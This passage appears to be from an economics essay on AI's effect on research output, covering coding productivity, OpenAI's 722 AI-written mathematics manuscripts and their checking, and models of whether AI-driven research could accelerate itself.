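Developers write 17 times as much code but release only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues say this is because people still have to review code and decide when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. With a σ of 0.25 and equal weights on code and human review, unlimited code would raise output at that stage by only 26 per cent if people did no more reviewing.

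The estimate of σ may be too low. If AI writes longer code to do the same job, 17 times as many lines are less than 17 times as much useful work, so less of the gain is lost between writing code and releasing it than the table suggests. Each release may also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases doesn't measure.

The comparison is fairly careful. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been equally active in the same week of the previous year, when fewer people had AI tools. They also ran the same analysis on new coding tools without AI, to check whether developers tend to adopt any new tool just as they start a busy project. The size of the effects changed in line with the release dates of major AI models, as one would expect if the models caused the effects.

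Users have not benefited much so far. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, sharply in two. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps find almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which, and they had no data on software that companies write for their own use. They cite a similar result from Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that LLMs tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell.

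Programmers can also misjudge their own speed. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Becker and others (2025) in which AI tools made experienced developers 19 per cent slower, although the developers thought the tools had made them faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on scientists' own estimates of the time they save.

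Laboratory science probably loses even more of the gain between the first stage and the last, because experiments take much longer than tests of new code.

### 722 manuscripts in mathematics

If AI can add researchers anywhere, it should do so first in mathematics, which has the fewest physical limits of any field.

In 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" there means only that he does not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. This was still useful, because it could save people from proving results that others had already published.

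The claims made in 2026 are much larger. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. These results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

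According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If all 4,000 problems, including the failures, took three hours each, the total comes to about 32 hours per group of results. That is still very little for a problem that specialists have failed to solve for years.

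If most of the proofs hold up, this is the best evidence so far that AI can act as additional researchers instead of only saving time for existing ones. Copies help most in cases like this, where a program can make thousands of attempts and somebody can check the answers. But people had already done part of the research by posing the problems and stating them precisely, so the release does not show that AI can decide which questions are worth asking.

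It can also be hard to tell how much sooner AI produced a result than people would have. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and carries a million-dollar prize. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, allege that OpenAI gained access to their data and used their ideas, which the company denies. If they are right, AI mainly sped up the completion of work that people had already begun.

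### Checking the proofs

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Together these are 2.4 per cent of the total, but they include only the problems that the company's own audit found in the first day or so, so the figure is not an error rate. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told the website Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. The independent mathematicians the company consulted about the release have not endorsed the results, and in October 2026 the best-known claims still lacked outside confirmation.

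Many of the manuscripts come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A proof checked this way is much stronger evidence than a written argument, but a person still has to confirm that the Lean version states the right problem. If a condition is missing or too strict, the computer may verify a proof of an easier statement.

People have to check the manuscripts that have no Lean version. If half of the 722 need checking and an expert takes two weeks over each, one person would need 14 years. A hundred people could finish in under two months, but each result needs specialists in its own subject, and they would have to put their own research aside. The proofs have become easy to produce, so experts' time to check them now limits how quickly mathematicians can use them. Wider use of Lean would relieve much of this shortage, but sciences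 where only another experiment can confirm a result don't have that option.

Some of the proofs may be correct but of little use to people. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Mathematicians often value a proof more for its methods than for its conclusion, because they can apply the methods to other problems. A verified proof that nobody understands still settles its own question, but mathematicians can't learn new methods from it unless a person or another AI rewrites it clearly.

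## Would faster AI research speed itself up further?

Faster AI research could speed itself up further, but the feedback is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating without more chips and people. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software further. Progress accelerates only if their extra research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

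### When does progress accelerate?

The condition follows from the idea production function. For AI software, let A be efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do per chip. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, the number of effective researchers, S, rises in proportion to A. Replacing S with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A = α × A^λ × A^(−β) = α × A^(λ−β)

If the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1, growth gets faster as A rises. If r is exactly 1, software keeps improving by the same percentage each year. If r is below 1, software still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year.

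The economy-wide values in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, give an r of about 0.3. Each doubling of A would then take about three times as long as the one before.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the condition with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. One researcher takes two months to write the two papers needed to double the software's efficiency, and the same chips can then run two researchers. The next doubling takes them three months if it requires six papers, but only a month and a half if it requires three.

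| Papers needed for each doubling | Months for each doubling | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

Improvements get harder to find in all three rows, but in the last row the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The times in that row add up to no more than eight months however many doublings there are, so the equation gives infinite progress after eight months. That is impossible, so r would have to fall before then.

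The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and λ affects how sharply it does. Suppose r is 3 and the first doubling takes 30 days. If λ is 1, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If λ is 0.4, they take 25, 21 and 17 days.

Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. With r at 0.7, λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes 30 days, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. Forethought compares this very roughly to the present yearly improvement in leading AI systems, which comes partly from more and better chips. But the 30-day figure is a guess about how much AI researchers would speed up progress when they first took over.

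### Estimates for AI software

Software has improved much faster than the economy for a given growth in research effort, so estimates of r are higher for software. When a technology and the research effort behind it both grow steadily, r is the technology's growth rate divided by that of research effort. For algorithms of all kinds, Forethought divides a typical efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives 4.

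Most of the other estimates that it collects come from Epoch AI:

| Area | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | 5 |

The estimates are very uncertain. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, so even the direction of the feedback is in doubt. Computer chess has the clearest data and is the only area in the table with a central estimate below 1.

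The estimate for image recognition also measures how cheaply developers can train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how cheaply a company can run one. A count of researchers in one field also leaves out ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, use a design feature called residual connections that came from computer vision. The estimate of r is too low if research in those other fields grew more slowly than the count, and too high if it grew faster.

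Forethought estimates r for AI software at about 1 to 4. This range includes up to a factor of two for improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, and another factor of two for entirely new capabilities. Both factors are judgements, and without them the case for an r well above 1 would be much weaker.

### Experiments need chips

The condition r > 1 assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research with the same chips. But these researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 90 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, and that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model.

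Whitfill and Wu find that fixing the number of chips changes the condition in a way that depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers' work. In the table, w is the weight of computing power in research.

| σ | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × (1 − w) > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is 1 and computing power has a weight of two thirds, r has to exceed 3. Most of Forethought's range of 1 to 4 is below that.

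If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if improvements get *easier* to find as software advances. Human researchers could then produce an acceleration by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. AI could still cause a temporary burst of progress. With σ at 0.75 and a two-thirds weight on computing power, unlimited AI researchers would multiply research effort by 3.4.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) gives computing power a much lower weight, 0.20, because staff pay accounts for about 80 per cent of the value that American research organisations add. This weight fits the long-run record fairly well, since computing power has doubled about every two years and the number of AI papers and patents about every ten. With a weight of 0.20, r would need to exceed only 1.25. But leading AI companies buy far more computing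 power than most research organisations do, so a weight of two thirds is probably more accurate for them.

The evidence on σ does not settle the question either. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates fall on opposite sides of 1 because computing power became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The higher estimate, 2.58, fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices another way. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, and its margin of error includes 1, but the estimate itself is below the threshold.

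### Can AI researchers make do with the same chips?

Forethought argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But a company would also use the better software to build stronger models, and its most useful experiments may be those close to the scale of its best model. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments at that scale, greater efficiency doesn't change how many the company can run.

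Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This saves chips, but a fixed saving does not change the condition for acceleration. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large experiments from small ones.

Forethought also expects AI researchers to find design flaws before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and analyse every result in depth. They could work more on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts or programs that help a model use tools. These are good reasons to think today's companies waste some of their chips. But this waste is limited, and Forethought lowers its estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 when the number of chips is fixed.

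The past estimates may also be too high because they come from years when computing power grew quickly. According to Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Some improvements may therefore have been valuable only because companies had more chips each year. But researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected more chips, and might find other methods if the supply stopped growing.

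Training time could also slow the acceleration, since a large model can take months to train. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. Training time would then delay an acceleration rather than prevent it, as long as efficiency kept improving.

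In practice the number of chips would grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also model an economic feedback, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This could produce an acceleration even if software alone could not, but a slower one, because factories, power supplies and data centres take time to build. In the first three months of 2026, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition.

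### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback instead of assuming that research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. They multiply three numbers:

1. how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which is r;
2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

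If the product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate without any growth in human labour or computing power.

For the first number, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. For the third, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. In past data, doubling the computing power raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same.

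With r at 1, doubling efficiency has to double research effort, so each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Nobody has measured the actual increase, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. In a later company survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, so doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only 48 per cent. The product of the three numbers is about 0.56.

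Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers, which also relied on people's own estimates, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The first number is just as uncertain, because one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows the product for these values, assuming research effort triples each year.

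| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most generous combination passes the threshold, and that result assumes that a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by the same proportion. If researchers' work has a weight of one third and computing power stays the same, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort only about 1.6-fold, and the highest value in the table falls to about 0.4.

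But the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point seems to be growing. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9 per cent per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but do not rule out that it could be soon.

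### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from below 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed.

The share of the work that Claude does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. If the 26 per cent used to take a quarter of the researchers' time and Claude now did it instantly, while everything else took as long as before, research would be only about a third faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's main constraint is now human review of the code, which Anthropic calls an example of Amdahl's law.

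Better evidence came in November, when METR published a review based on internal data and staff interviews. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year earlier. A report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, but is very unsure of that share. It thinks growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up.

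In informal polls at the company, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Progress on the models sped up far less, just as programmers' gains in code written are much larger than their gains in software released.

METR's estimate has serious limits. It relies on Anthropic's own index of test results, which covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to readers, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

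A doubled pace also does not show that the feedback can sustain itself, because adding many AI researchers speeds up progress at first even if r is well below 1. The feedback sustains itself only if the pace keeps rising while the number of chips and people stays the same, and no leading company has stopped adding either for long enough to test this.

AI still mostly does supporting work. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use Claude mainly as an assistant, although it saw signs that fully independent contributions could soon matter more. Cunningham and colleagues cite company reports in which models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared research decisions, Mythos Preview chose better than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. If AI becomes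 better than people at choosing what to try, it could ease a bottleneck that faster coding leaves in place.

Forecasters surveyed in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 8 per cent. Both groups answered before most of the speed-up that METR found.

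### How long could an acceleration last?

An acceleration could begin and soon stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give two causes. First, AI may improve only some of the necessary algorithms. If two processes each use half of a company's computing power and AI cuts the use of one to almost nothing, total efficiency only doubles, and further progress depends on the other process. Second, an algorithm may be close to its limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

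They also distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. AI could quickly get better at problems with a clear score, including many in mathematics and software, but improve slowly at work that is harder to judge. Such an acceleration would help some sciences much more than others.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks this claim needs unusually strong evidence, because growth rarely keeps accelerating for long. Good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and computing hardware has physical and financial limits. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance,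 as in chess.

Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find does not rule out an acceleration, because r already allows for this. In Forethought's example with an r of 1.7, each doubling takes 50 per cent more papers than the last, and progress still speeds up. The argument from chess depends on how progress is measured. Erdil and colleagues count 100 rating points as a doubling of efficiency, so a steady rise in a program's rating means exponential growth in its efficiency. If AI only has to supply more researchers of human ability, efficiency is the right measure. If AI has to become vastly more intelligent than people, Thorstad's objection is stronger, because nobody knows how much more intelligence a doubling of efficiency would bring.

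Physical limits must eventually stop the process, but knowing that they exist doesn't help much in predicting when. Forethought points out that the first AI able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation for training than a human brain uses while growing up. That suggests plenty of room for improvement, although the comparison leaves out the long evolutionary history that brains also benefit from.

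Thorstad's strongest argument is the one about bottlenecks, because it does not depend on a definition of intelligence and has a concrete example in the chips needed for experiments. We cannot tell from Whitfill and Wu's data whether AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people.
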